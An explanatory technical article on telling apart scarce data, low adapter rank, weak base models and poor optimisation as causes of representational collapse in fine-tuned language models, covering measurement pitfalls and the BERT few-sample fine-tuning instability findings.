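# Data scarcity or architectural limits: finding the cause of representational collapse in fine-tuned models

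## Collapsed and orthogonal representations, and how they are measured

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. This changes the model's representations, the lists of numbers it computes internally for each piece of text. When the dataset is small, the representations sometimes crowd into a few dimensions, or the direction meant to represent a newly taught concept is unrelated to the expected one. Researchers call the crowding, and several related faults, representational collapse. Too little data can cause these problems, but so can a badly chosen adapter (a small add-on that many teams train in place of the whole model), a weak base model or a poor training recipe.

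In a typical case, a researcher wants a language model to recognise a category of incident report that a company has just invented, and has 50 labelled examples. The researcher trains an adapter on them, computes the model's direction for the new category, and compares it with the direction for "safety incident", an older category that should be close. The cosine between the two is 0.01, so they are nearly at right angles. Annotating more examples would take weeks. Training a larger adapter would take an afternoon, but would help only if the adapter's size was the problem. The right choice depends on how to interpret the cosine, which is hard to do from that value alone.

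### Hidden states, concept directions and adapters

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector per token, called the hidden state, which has 4,096 entries in many mid-sized models. Researchers represent a whole text with one vector by taking the hidden state of its last token or averaging the hidden states of all its tokens.

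A concept direction is usually the mean hidden state over texts that show the concept minus the mean over texts that do not. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses 100 examples for each mean. With far fewer examples, estimation error alone pulls the cosines between directions towards zero.

Full fine-tuning trains every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of the weight matrices:

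W′ = W + (α/r) BA

Here W is the frozen matrix, α is a fixed scaling factor, and r is the adapter's rank, which is the number of columns in B and rows in A. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B and A hold 65,536 each, or 131,072 in total, which is 128 times fewer.

Whatever the training data, this addition can shift the output of that one matrix only within a 16-dimensional subspace. The hidden states are not limited to 16 dimensions, because the frozen W still contributes as before, several matrices usually have their own adapters, and later layers mix the results nonlinearly. A low dimension count in the hidden states therefore does not prove that the adapter was too small.

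### What "collapse" covers

Representational collapse can refer to at least three different changes. The hidden states may use fewer dimensions, the hidden states of unrelated texts may become more alike, or the model may lose information that other tasks need. *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) uses the term in the third sense. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the first change spectral collapse and the second angular collapse. It also defines distributional collapse, in which texts from different domains become harder to tell apart; functional collapse, in which outputs are overconfident; and update collapse, in which adapters from successive training stages reuse the same directions.

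Hidden states often lose dimensions and become more similar at the same time. *ShiftRAG* (2026), a study of language models as search encoders, tracked both changes through the layers of Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. In the late layers, the hidden states of different tokens became more aligned while their effective rank, a count of dimensions in use, fell. But hidden states can also be similar without losing dimensions. If they all contain the same large constant component, any two texts look alike even though the variation around that constant fills the whole space. Losing dimensions also doesn't necessarily mean losing information. Liu and colleagues note that a training stage may lower the rank of the hidden states and still make domains easier to separate.

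The choice of vector matters as much. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examined Mamba, a language model that carries a running state through the text instead of using attention. For ten sentences on unrelated subjects, the final running states had a mean cosine of 0.9999, while the averaged token outputs had a mean cosine of 0.453. The final states for a sentence about a cat and one about quantum entanglement differed only in the third or fourth decimal place of each entry. This model had not been fine-tuned, so a researcher who fine-tuned it and then looked only at the final state could easily attribute the existing collapse to fine-tuning.

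Orthogonality differs from collapse. It is a relation between two directions, so a representation can only be orthogonal to something else. It is not necessarily a fault. A truly new concept need not lie along the direction of an old one, and orthogonal directions have the advantage that moving along one does not change the position along the other.

Adapters can be nearly orthogonal and still work. Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models*, trained rank-16 adapters for eight image-classification tasks on seven vision models that shared an architecture but differed in their pretraining data. Weight updates for the same task on different models had a mean absolute cosine of 0.00134, yet the adapters raised average accuracy from 59.85% to 90.34%. Two adapters trained on the same model and task from different random seeds had a cosine of 0.424. Watanabe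 and colleagues add that a low cosine does not establish that two updates act independently. These cosines compare directions among weights, whereas the incident-report case concerns directions among hidden states, but in both cases a cosine near zero is compatible with successful training.

### Counting the dimensions in use

To count dimensions, a researcher runs n texts through the model, stacks the hidden states as rows of a table, subtracts the average row, and computes the covariance. Its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … give the variance along a set of perpendicular axes, the largest first. This list is the spectrum. Writing pᵢ for the share of the total variance on axis i,

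effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

The effective rank and the participation ratio both equal k when the variance is spread evenly over k axes, and both equal 1 when it all lies on one. For eigenvalues of 6, 2, 1 and 1, the shares of variance are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Their entropy is 1.089, so the effective rank is e^1.089, or 2.97. The participation ratio is 100/42, or 2.38. It gives more weight to the dominant eigenvalues and less to the small ones than the effective rank does, which is why Liu and colleagues report both.

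| Variance along four axes | Ordinary rank | Effective rank | Participation ratio | Effective rank from singular values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 6, 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 2.97 | 2.38 | 3.71 |
| 9, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 2.85 |

The ordinary rank stays at 4 throughout, because it counts any axis with variance above zero. The last column is included because conventions differ. Roy and Vetterli defined the measure in their 2007 paper *The Effective Rank*, taking the shares from a matrix's singular values. For the centred table of hidden states, these are proportional to the square roots of the variances, which makes the shares more even. Someone who measured the base model (6, 2, 1, 1) from eigenvalues and the tuned model (9, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25) from singular values would get 2.97 and 2.85, and would miss a severe collapse. Some papers, including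 one by Liu and colleagues, also divide the effective rank by the number of dimensions and report a fraction.

Some studies instead compute the effective rank of the adapter's update BA, which is a different quantity. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) did this for models trained by reinforcement learning, where "collapse" meant the model stopped working. A collapsed run at rank 256 could have a higher effective rank than a working run at rank 64, and *Structure Over Scale* concludes that effective rank is useful as a diagnostic but does not predict quality.

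### Comparing directions, texts and models

The cosine of two vectors u and v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). It is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. As a measure of how alike inputs have become, researchers average it over many random pairs of texts:

mean cosine = (1/N) Σ cos(h(xᵢ), h(yᵢ))

*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) averages the cosine similarity between random representations over 10,000 pairs per layer. Kawin Ethayarajh's *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) established this average as the baseline to subtract from other cosine measures. The subtraction matters because the raw value can be high in a healthy model. In the middle layers of UniAR, a model that handles both text and images, *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*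 found a mean cosine of 0.75 between random text activations and 0.65 between text and image activations.

A shared offset from the origin explains the high cosine similarity between hidden states. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged the hidden states of each token type in GPT-2. At the last layer, the typical distance between these averages and their common centre was only 0.3 times the centre's distance from the origin. If the deviations from the centre are unrelated to one another, this ratio implies a typical cosine of about 1/(1 + 0.3²), or 0.92. A few coordinates may account for most of the effect. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) traced the cosine between any two tokens largely to a handful of "rogue" dimensions.

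The usual correction is centring, which means subtracting the average hidden state before taking cosines. A concept direction doesn't need centring, because it is the difference between two averages and the offset they share cancels. For random texts, centring makes the mean cosine useless as a measure of spread, because centred vectors sum to zero and their positive and negative cosines largely cancel. *IsoScore* (2021) showed that the centred mean indicates a perfectly even spread however the points are distributed. Squaring each centred cosine before averaging avoids the cancellation. For vectors of equal length, the mean square is one over the participation ratio.

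Text length also distorts raw cosines. Averaging over a text's tokens preserves the offset but shrinks the token-to-token variation, so longer texts look more alike. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) derives this for tokens drawn independently around a common mean. Under that assumption, a cosine of 0.5 between single tokens rises to about 0.91 between texts of 10 tokens and 0.99 between texts of 100. Real tokens are not independent, so the exact figures will differ, but texts being compared should be the same length.

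Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two whole sets of representations, for example those of the same texts before and after tuning. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, define its linear form for two tables X and Y with centred columns:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In plain terms, CKA asks whether texts that were close together before are still close together afterwards. It is 1 if the pattern of similarities is unchanged and 0 if nothing of it remains. Rotating the whole space or scaling it uniformly has no effect on the result. A rotation can turn every direction to a right angle with its former position while CKA stays at exactly 1, so a high CKA and a concept direction with cosine zero to its old self do not contradict each other.

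Neither measure shows whether a representation is still useful. Aghajanyan and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every representation changes its distance from the original without changing what it can express. They turned instead to a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on frozen hidden states:

accuracy = (number of new texts the probe labels correctly) / (number of new texts)

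The probe must be tested on new texts because, with 4,096 dimensions and 50 training examples, a linear classifier can almost always fit any labels, even random ones. Accuracy with shuffled labels gives a floor for comparison. Training a fresh probe on the tuned model tests whether the information is still there. If the fresh probe succeeds where the base model's probe fails, the information has moved rather than collapsed.

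### What chance and small samples produce

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, so 95% of random pairs have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. The researcher's cosine of 0.01 is therefore consistent with two unrelated directions. A cosine of 0.10 would also look nearly orthogonal on a plot, but it is more than six standard deviations above the mean for random pairs.

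The point applies more strongly to weights, which have millions of dimensions. *Mostly Reading* (2026) compared 150 rank-8 adapters and found a mean cosine of 0.0066 across the 11,175 pairs. Cosines between random updates of the same shapes had a standard deviation of about 0.00002. Even the least similar pair of adapters was 192 standard deviations above zero, so the adapters were clearly related despite being nearly orthogonal.

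When a direction is matched to the closest of many candidates, their cosine should be compared with the largest cosine expected by chance. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) matched each of 16,384 directions from tuned models to its closest counterpart in the base model, and reported an average cosine of 0.071 against an expected value of about zero. But the largest of about 16,000 random cosines in 3,584 dimensions is also about 0.07, so the comparison gives no good evidence of alignment beyond chance.

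For hidden states, 1/64 is probably too strict a baseline, because it is only right if the states vary equally across all 4,096 dimensions, and they never do. If the states have a participation ratio of 40, two directions drawn from among them have a typical cosine of about 1/√40, or 0.16, so a cosine of 0.10 is unremarkable. A safer baseline is the spread of cosines between directions for concepts known to be unrelated, measured in the same model and layer.

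Dimension counts have a baseline of their own. After centring, n hidden states sum to zero, so the last is fixed by the others and the covariance has rank at most n − 1. Fifty texts can never show more than 49 dimensions out of 4,096, however rich the model's representations are. The bias sets in well before that ceiling. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived an approximate rule for the participation ratio of P texts measured on Q neurons:

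1/measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true

With 50 texts and 4,096 neurons, a true value of 200 is measured as about 40. If tuning halved the true value to 100, the measured value would drop only to 33. With 500 texts, the measured values would be about 138 and 82. A researcher who measured the base model on 500 texts and the tuned one on 50 would see a fall from 138 to 40 even if the model had not changed. Chun and colleagues provide a corrected estimator and test it on the hidden states of Llama 3, where the uncorrected measure was much too low on small samples but preserved the overall profile across layers. In contrast, *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) shows that averaging each token's state over too few contexts leaves noise that adds variance in every dimension and inflates the count.

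Ordinary CKA is also unreliable on small samples, but it hides change, whereas the dimension count exaggerates it. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) shows that CKA approaches 1 for unrelated random data when there are few samples and many dimensions. By the paper's approximation, two unrelated sets of 50 vectors in 4,096 dimensions score about 0.99. With the same 50 texts, a model can therefore appear collapsed by the dimension count and almost unchanged by CKA. Murphy and colleagues recommend a debiased version of CKA and a control in which the rows of one table are shuffled. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that calibrating ordinary CKA against shuffled data gives nearly the same answer as debiasing.

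The researcher with 50 examples needs at least a held-out probe set of several hundred texts, matched in length and run through both the base and the tuned model. If the new direction still looks unrelated to the expected one, or the dimension count has still dropped, four explanations remain. The 50 examples may be too few or too similar to identify the concept, so training fitted whatever else they had in common. The adapter may have too low a rank, or be in the wrong layers, to make the change the task requires. The base model may lack the features any adapter would need to build the concept. Or the data and adapter may have been sufficient, but the optimisation failed because of a bad learning rate, too few steps or an unlucky seed.

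## How too little data and too small an adapter can leave the same trace

Too few examples and too low a rank are hard to tell apart because both restrict a weight update to a few directions. The rank restriction follows from the adapter's shape, and the data restriction follows from the form of the gradient.

### Why updates stay in the span of the inputs

Take a single linear layer that multiplies an input vector x by a matrix W. For training example i, let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to W is

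∇W = g₁x₁ᵀ + g₂x₂ᵀ + … + gₙxₙᵀ

Each term is a column times a row, and the row is always a training input. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of this sum at every step, so after any number of steps the total change ΔW is still a sum of columns times training inputs. If u is orthogonal to every training input, then every xᵢᵀu is zero and ΔW u = 0, so the layer maps u to the same output as before training. The rank of ΔW is also at most m, the number of linearly independent inputs.

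An adapter of rank r also caps the rank of the update, at r. With 50 unrelated inputs and a rank-16 adapter, the adapter's cap is lower than the data's. If the 50 inputs are paraphrases of five reports, they lie close to five directions, so the data's cap is effectively lower than the adapter's. A rank-64 adapter would then learn much the same update as a rank-16 one.

Too little data and too small an adapter can each produce the same fall in the dimension count. Suppose a model's hidden states have a variance of 1 along each of 100 axes, so that the participation ratio is 100. Tuning then adds a variance of 50 along one axis. The participation ratio falls to 150²/(51² + 99), or 8.3, although the other 99 axes have not changed. Either a dataset with one dominant direction or a rank-1 adapter could have caused this. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that successive training stages that reuse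 a small subspace add variance along a few directions, which lowers the participation ratio even while task performance improves.

The argument applies less strictly to real models, for several reasons. A language model gives each layer one input vector per token, so 50 texts of 200 tokens supply 10,000 vectors, more than enough to span 4,096 dimensions. The hard cap disappears, but a softer one remains because tokens from similar texts vary mostly along the same few directions. Inputs to the deeper layers also change during training as earlier layers are updated. Each update stays within the span of that step's inputs, but the updates together can span more dimensions. Finally, the derivation assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each entry of the gradient separately, which can push an update out of the span.

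### Features that change only where there is data

Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, worked out what the span argument implies for full fine-tuning. In their model, a pretrained matrix turns the input into features, and a newly added linear head turns the features into a prediction. Training both together changes the features only along the directions that the data cover. The head adapts to the changed features and then no longer suits the unchanged ones. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

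A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the input has two coordinates, the correct output is their sum, and the single pretrained feature is that sum. The head is one number that starts at 0 and should be 1. The second coordinate is zero in every training input. Training only the head brings it to 1, and the model is then correct on all inputs. Training the head and the feature together raises both the head and the feature's weight on the first coordinate until their product is 1. With very small steps, the head stops at 0.786 and the weight at 1.272. The feature's weight on the second coordinate is still 1, so the model multiplies that coordinate by 0.786, which is 21% too low, even though the training error is zero.

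Kumar and colleagues proved that, in their linear setting, an error of this kind persists at every moment of training, so stopping early does not remove it. They then tested image models on ten pairs of datasets in which the test images differed from the training images:

| Method | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
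| Head first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The training sets ranged from about 20,000 examples to over a million. Distortion therefore depends on what the data don't cover, and even a large dataset can miss a lot. In the incident-report case, 50 more reports from the same department might not help much.

However, the linear picture exaggerates the contrast. On a dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. As predicted, the features of familiar images moved farther, but only slightly farther. In a deep network, the features of text unlike the training data will rarely stay fixed during fine-tuning.

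### Neural collapse, and how much of it applies to language models

Long training can also reduce the dimension count, whatever the data or the adapter. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training image classifiers well after the models had stopped making errors on the training set. The last-layer features of each class shrank towards the class mean. After centring, the class means moved towards equal lengths and equal pairwise angles, with a cosine of −1/(C − 1) for C classes. They named this neural collapse.

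In the limit of training, the features of C balanced classes occupy exactly C − 1 dimensions. That is nine dimensions for a ten-class model, and one for a model that only separates the new incident category from everything else. A participation ratio near 1 on the training texts could therefore mean that the classifier has learned to separate its two classes.

These experiments used balanced classes with hundreds or thousands of images each, so scarcity did not cause the collapse. The collapse usually did no harm either. In 18 of 21 combinations of dataset and network, test accuracy was higher at the end of training than when training error reached zero. But a small dataset can bring collapse on sooner. A model can fit 50 examples quickly, so more of a fixed-length run comes after training error has reached zero. The resulting collapse looks like a consequence of scarce data, but a shorter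 run might avoid it.

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) showed that features can collapse on the training set without collapsing on test images. It also described several settings in which stronger collapse on the training set coincided with worse test or transfer performance. Measuring collapse on a held-out probe set avoids mistaking collapse of the training examples for a general loss of variety in the features.

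Unlike in image classification, the classes in language model pretraining are the possible next tokens, which number in the tens of thousands and have very unequal frequencies, and training stops long before the error reaches zero. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) measured hundreds of language models and found that the properties of neural collapse strengthen with model size and training and correlate with generalisation, but that collapse remains far from complete. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) split the variance of hidden states in 14 models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In 13 of them, 79–91% of the variance came from differences in context between occurrences of the same token. Full collapse would erase those differences, which carry information about the preceding text.

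A language model tuned as a classifier is closer to the original setting, but *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of neural collapse in BERT-Base, a small text encoder, within a standard number of training steps on either of two large datasets, CivilComments and MultiNLI. Training for hundreds of passes on fifty examples could give a different result, so neural collapse remains a possible cause in small-data runs, but it can't be assumed.

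### How a random start can choose the direction

Scarce data can also produce orthogonal directions, because many different updates fit the same examples. Adding a matrix to the weights does not change the training outputs if that matrix maps every training input to zero. With 50 inputs in 4,096 dimensions, the training data leave at least 4,046 input directions unconstrained. In the linear case, full fine-tuning does not change how the weights act on these directions, but LoRA does, because its matrix A starts with random entries.

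Writing s for α/r, the gradients of the two adapter matrices are

∇B = s ∇W Aᵀ and ∇A = s Bᵀ∇W

B starts at zero, so at first A receives no gradient. If A₀ is the random starting value of A and η is the learning rate, the first step of gradient descent gives the weight update

ΔW = −η s² ∇W A₀ᵀA₀

This is the update full fine-tuning would make, filtered through the r random directions in A₀. In BERT-base, whose width is 768, a random subspace of rank 8 captures on average only 8/768, or about 1%, of the differences between classes. Two runs with different seeds filter the gradient through different subspaces. For a single training input, the cosine between their first updates averages about 0.01, which is consistent with chance, yet both updates reduce the loss. The partly aligned adapters of Watanabe and colleagues suggest that longer training can bring such runs closer together.

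The random start also affects inputs that the data do not cover. If a direction u is at right angles to every training input, Au keeps its starting value A₀u, so the adapter changes the output for u by sBA₀u, which is generally not zero once training has changed B. LoRA can therefore shift the representations of unrelated text, and the shift depends on the seed.

The data can leave the concept direction undetermined in the same way. Suppose the 50 incident reports all describe the new kind of hazard and all use the same template. Either the hazard or the template is enough to separate them from other texts. If A₀ happens to pass more of the template, training will mostly amplify the template, and the learned direction may be nearly orthogonal to "safety incident". Reports in other formats would show which feature defines the category, whereas a higher rank would only let more of both features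 through.

In *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?*, Subedi, Shen and Zhao (2026) tested how much the starting directions matter. They trained rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices of BERT-base for six classification tasks, with 16 to 256 labelled examples in total and three seeds per setting. Their method, PivotLoRA, replaces the random rows of A with the directions along which the frozen model's representations of the training examples vary most. After three passes through the data, it also makes the rows of A perpendicular and of unit length, and adjusts B so that BA stays the same. They also ran tests on two Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

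| Model and labelled examples | Width divided by examples | Mean gain over LoRA, in points | Settings improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 16–64 | 12–48 | 6.9 | 18 of 18 |
| BERT-base, 128–256 | 3–6 | 3.2 | 11 of 12 |
| BERT-base, full training sets | below 0.4 | 0.4 | 3 of 6 |
| Llama, 64 | 64 | 3.8 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama, 256 | 16 | 0.4 | 2 of 5 |

The advantage of a good start fades as data accumulate, as expected from the argument about free directions. It also varies by task. Subedi and colleagues measured how much of the difference between classes fell within the chosen starting subspace for each task. Across seven tasks with 64 examples, that share correlated with the gain at 0.93. It reached 84% on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, where accuracy rose from 64.0% to 83.4%. Ordinary LoRA of the same rank reached 94.0% when trained on the full AG News training set, so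 the limit of rank 8 did not cause its 64.0% accuracy with 64 examples.

A control experiment supports the importance of direction. PivotLoRA also gives the columns of B different learning rates. When Subedi and colleagues kept those rates but returned to random directions, accuracy on AG News was 44.4%, compared with 75.1% with the data-derived directions and no rescaling. But the random-direction results varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 26.8 points.

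On three tasks with 64 examples, PivotLoRA's average score was 0.139 higher than ordinary LoRA's when both used the same learning rate. When Subedi and colleagues chose the best of three learning rates for each method, the lead fell to 0.045. Tuning the learning rate therefore removed about two-thirds of a gap that might have been blamed on scarce data or a poor starting subspace. The study measured task performance, not the geometry of hidden states, so its support for the proposed route to orthogonal concept directions is indirect.

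The scale of the random start, A₀, also matters. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA* (Xu, Min and colleagues, 2025) analysed adapters in matrix factorisation, a simpler problem, where the required change had rank one. Training begins near a saddle point, a flat place that is not a minimum, and turns the adapter towards the required direction before the loss falls quickly. A smaller A₀ gives better alignment and a lower final loss, but takes longer. In the BERT experiments, however, ordinary LoRA usually did worse with a smaller A₀. Those runs had 15 passes through the data, which is only 60 steps with 64 examples, so they may have ended before a smaller A₀ could help.

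### Approximation error and estimation error

Statistical learning theory offers a way to separate the two limits. Approximation error is the error left over because no setting of the adapter can express the required change. Estimation error arises because the data do not determine which setting is right. Khazem (2026), in *AdapterTune*, derived a bound of this form for small add-on modules placed after the blocks of a vision transformer. These modules pass each hidden state through a bottleneck of width r, so r plays the same part as in LoRA. If the ideal change to the hidden states is a matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, then

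excess error ≲ K √(σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …) + Õ(√(Ldr/n))

K is a constant, L is the number of adapted blocks, d is the width of the model, and n is the number of training examples. The Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The first term, the approximation error, contains the part of the ideal change that lies beyond the r strongest directions, and more data cannot reduce it. The second term is the estimation error, which halves when n quadruples and doubles when r quadruples.

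The bound is useful for predicting the direction of these effects, but not their size. For a transformer with 12 blocks, a width of 384 and r = 16, the second term is about 1.2 with 50,000 examples and 38 with 50, ignoring the hidden constants, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. The derivation also assumes that the ideal change is linear and that the blocks are independent.

Khazem's measurements on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, give some support to the approximation term, but they mainly show that rank hardly mattered on this task. Accuracy was 97.56% at rank 8, 97.61% at 16, 97.75% at 32 and 97.85% at 64. Khazem reads this as the diminishing returns that the theorem predicts, but the gains per doubling were 0.05, 0.14 and 0.10 points, and the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 0.11.

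The harder tasks are more informative. On street-number photographs, the rank-16 modules trailed full fine-tuning by 1.17 points in the 384-wide model, and raising the rank to 64 closed about half the gap, as expected if the adapter was too small. On food photographs, the modules trailed by 4.55 points in a 192-wide model and 1.44 in the 384-wide one, but led by 6.5 in a 768-wide one. Khazem attributes the deficits to narrow bottlenecks in narrow models. But 16 directions are 8% of the width of the smallest model and only 2% of the largest, where the modules did best. The quality of the base model's features probably explains more of this pattern than the fraction of directions the adapter can reach.

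The evidence on estimation error is weaker. The average gap between training and test accuracy was 1.7–2.7 points for the modules and 11–13 for full fine-tuning, which trains far more parameters. But every method used the same learning rate, which may have been unsuitable for full fine-tuning and so may account for part of the gap. On CIFAR-100, the widest model scored 80.7% with full fine-tuning and 81.5% with only the head trained, even though full fine-tuning can represent anything that training the head can. Khazem varied r but not n, and so did not test the predicted effect of more data.

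The decomposition still gives distinct predictions for experiments that change one quantity at a time:

| Main limit | More varied examples, same rank | Higher rank, same examples |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Held-out error falls; runs on different samples agree more | Held-out error stays flat or rises |
| Too low a rank | Held-out error levels off early; training error may rise | Training and held-out error both fall |
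| Both | Some improvement, then a plateau | Little or no improvement |

In the second row, training error can rise with more data because a small adapter can often fit 50 examples of a task that it could not fit in full. The adapter may therefore be too small even when training error on a small dataset is low. High training error can also result from a poor learning rate or too few steps, so it does not prove that the adapter is too small.

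The case where both limits apply is the easiest to misread. Suppose a task needs changes in 20 directions, the examples determine only five of them, and the adapter has rank 8. Raising the rank to 64 would not help, because the data would still determine only five directions, and a researcher who stopped there would conclude that rank 8 was enough. With enough varied examples to determine all 20 directions, the rank-8 adapter could still learn only eight, and raising the rank would then help.

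## BERT tuned on 1,000 examples: small data blamed, too few steps found

In most training recipes, a smaller dataset also means a shorter run, so researchers can easily mistake the effect of too little training for that of too little data. They did so for about two years with BERT-large, a text encoder with 24 layers and 340 million parameters.

The standard method added a new output layer to BERT and trained all the weights for three epochs, or passes through the data. On small datasets, some runs ended no better than a classifier that always picks the most common label, while others with the same settings and a different random seed worked well. *Sentence Encoders on STILTs* (2018) reported such failures with 5,000 training examples and reduced them by first training on a larger related task. Lee, Cho and Kang (2019), in *Mixout*, noted that tuning sometimes failed on datasets of fewer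 than 10,000 examples. They randomly reset weights to their pretrained values during training, expecting this to limit catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns a new task.

The largest study of the problem, *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), seemed to confirm that small datasets cause it, but its models also trained for fewer steps on the smaller datasets. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times, changing only the output layer's starting weights and the order of the data. On three datasets of 2,500 to 8,600 examples, many runs failed, and scores had a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.10, compared with 0.003 on a set of 67,000 film-review sentences. Every run lasted three epochs at a batch size of 16, which is about 470 steps for the smallest dataset and 12,600 for the largest.

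### The 1,000-example test

In *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) separated the effects of dataset size and training length. They drew 1,000 random examples from each of three datasets: CoLA (is this sentence grammatical?), MRPC (do these two sentences mean the same?) and QNLI (does this passage answer the question?). They tuned BERT-large on each sample with 25 seeds for three epochs, and again with 25 seeds for the number of steps in three epochs on the full dataset. The longer runs made about 11 passes through the MRPC sample, 26 through the CoLA sample and 314 through the QNLI sample.

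When BERT was tuned on 1,000 examples for three epochs, many more runs failed than on the full datasets. When it was tuned on 1,000 examples for as many steps as on the full datasets, scores varied almost as little as with the full data. No run failed on MRPC or QNLI, and only one failed on CoLA. Scores on new examples were still lower than with the full data on all three tasks. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the number of steps, not the size of the dataset itself, determines whether tuning is stable.

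They gave exact figures for a fourth dataset, SciTail, which is built from science questions:

| Training examples | Epochs | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,596 | 3 | 95.1% | 0.4 | 96.0% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 69.8% | 17.9 | 89.4% |
| 1,000 | 71 | 87.5% | 0.9 | 89.1% |

Cutting the data lowered the mean by 25.3 points, and training for more steps recovered 17.7. The remaining 7.6 points are a better estimate of the loss caused by having fewer examples. The best run was no better after 71 epochs than after three, so the extra steps mainly helped runs that would otherwise have failed. A researcher who trained only one model for three epochs and got a failed run would probably have asked for more data.

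### Why forgetting was a symptom

To test the forgetting explanation, Mosbach and colleagues took three failed and three successful models tuned on RTE, a dataset of 2,491 sentence pairs for judging whether one sentence follows from the other. They measured how well each model could still predict hidden words in Wikipedia text, the task BERT learned in pretraining. They then replaced the top layers with the original pretrained ones, one layer at a time.

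The failed models had become much worse at predicting words, but restoring about 10 of the 24 layers was often enough to recover this ability. The successful models had also lost some of it in their top layers, though far less. This comparison covers only six models, and the training loss is stronger evidence. Catastrophic forgetting normally accompanies learning a new task, but in ten failed runs the loss stayed near ln 2, or 0.693, which is what a model gets by giving both labels equal probability. These models had forgotten part of the old task without learning the new one. Mosbach and colleagues therefore argue that failed optimisation caused the forgetting.

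Vanishing gradients could explain how this happens. In a failed run, the gradients were sizeable in the top layers but almost vanished in the lower ones. In a successful run, the gradients were also small for the first 70 steps but then grew, and by the end they were nearly 100 times larger than in the failed run. RoBERTa and ALBERT, two related encoders, showed the same pattern. In failed runs, the top layers kept changing while most of the network barely moved. Anyone who measured only the last layer's hidden states would probably have found a large change even though the model had learned nothing about its task.

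### Adam's missing bias correction

Part of the trouble came from the optimiser. At each step t, Adam updates a running average m of the gradient g and another, v, of its square:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ and vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

Each weight then moves by the learning rate α times −mₜ/√vₜ, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, so their early values are too small. The original Adam corrects this by dividing mₜ by 1 − β₁ᵗ and vₜ by 1 − β₂ᵗ, which is the same as replacing α with

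αₜ = α √(1 − β₂ᵗ) / (1 − β₁ᵗ)

BERT's developers left this correction out, and the developers of several popular software libraries copied them. With the usual values of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the correction multiplies α by 0.32 at step 1, 0.15 at step 10, 0.31 at step 100 and 0.80 at step 1,000. Without it, the update is about 6.5 times too large at step 10 and more than three times too large at step 100. Updates remain too large throughout a 200-step run, but only for the early part of a long one.

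Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, independently found the same fault. They tuned BERT-large on four small datasets with 50 seeds each, with and without the correction. Without it, 48% of the runs on RTE scored below 55%, which is close to guessing. The correction greatly reduced the spread of scores on all four datasets but made no difference on the full MNLI, a much larger set of sentence pairs.

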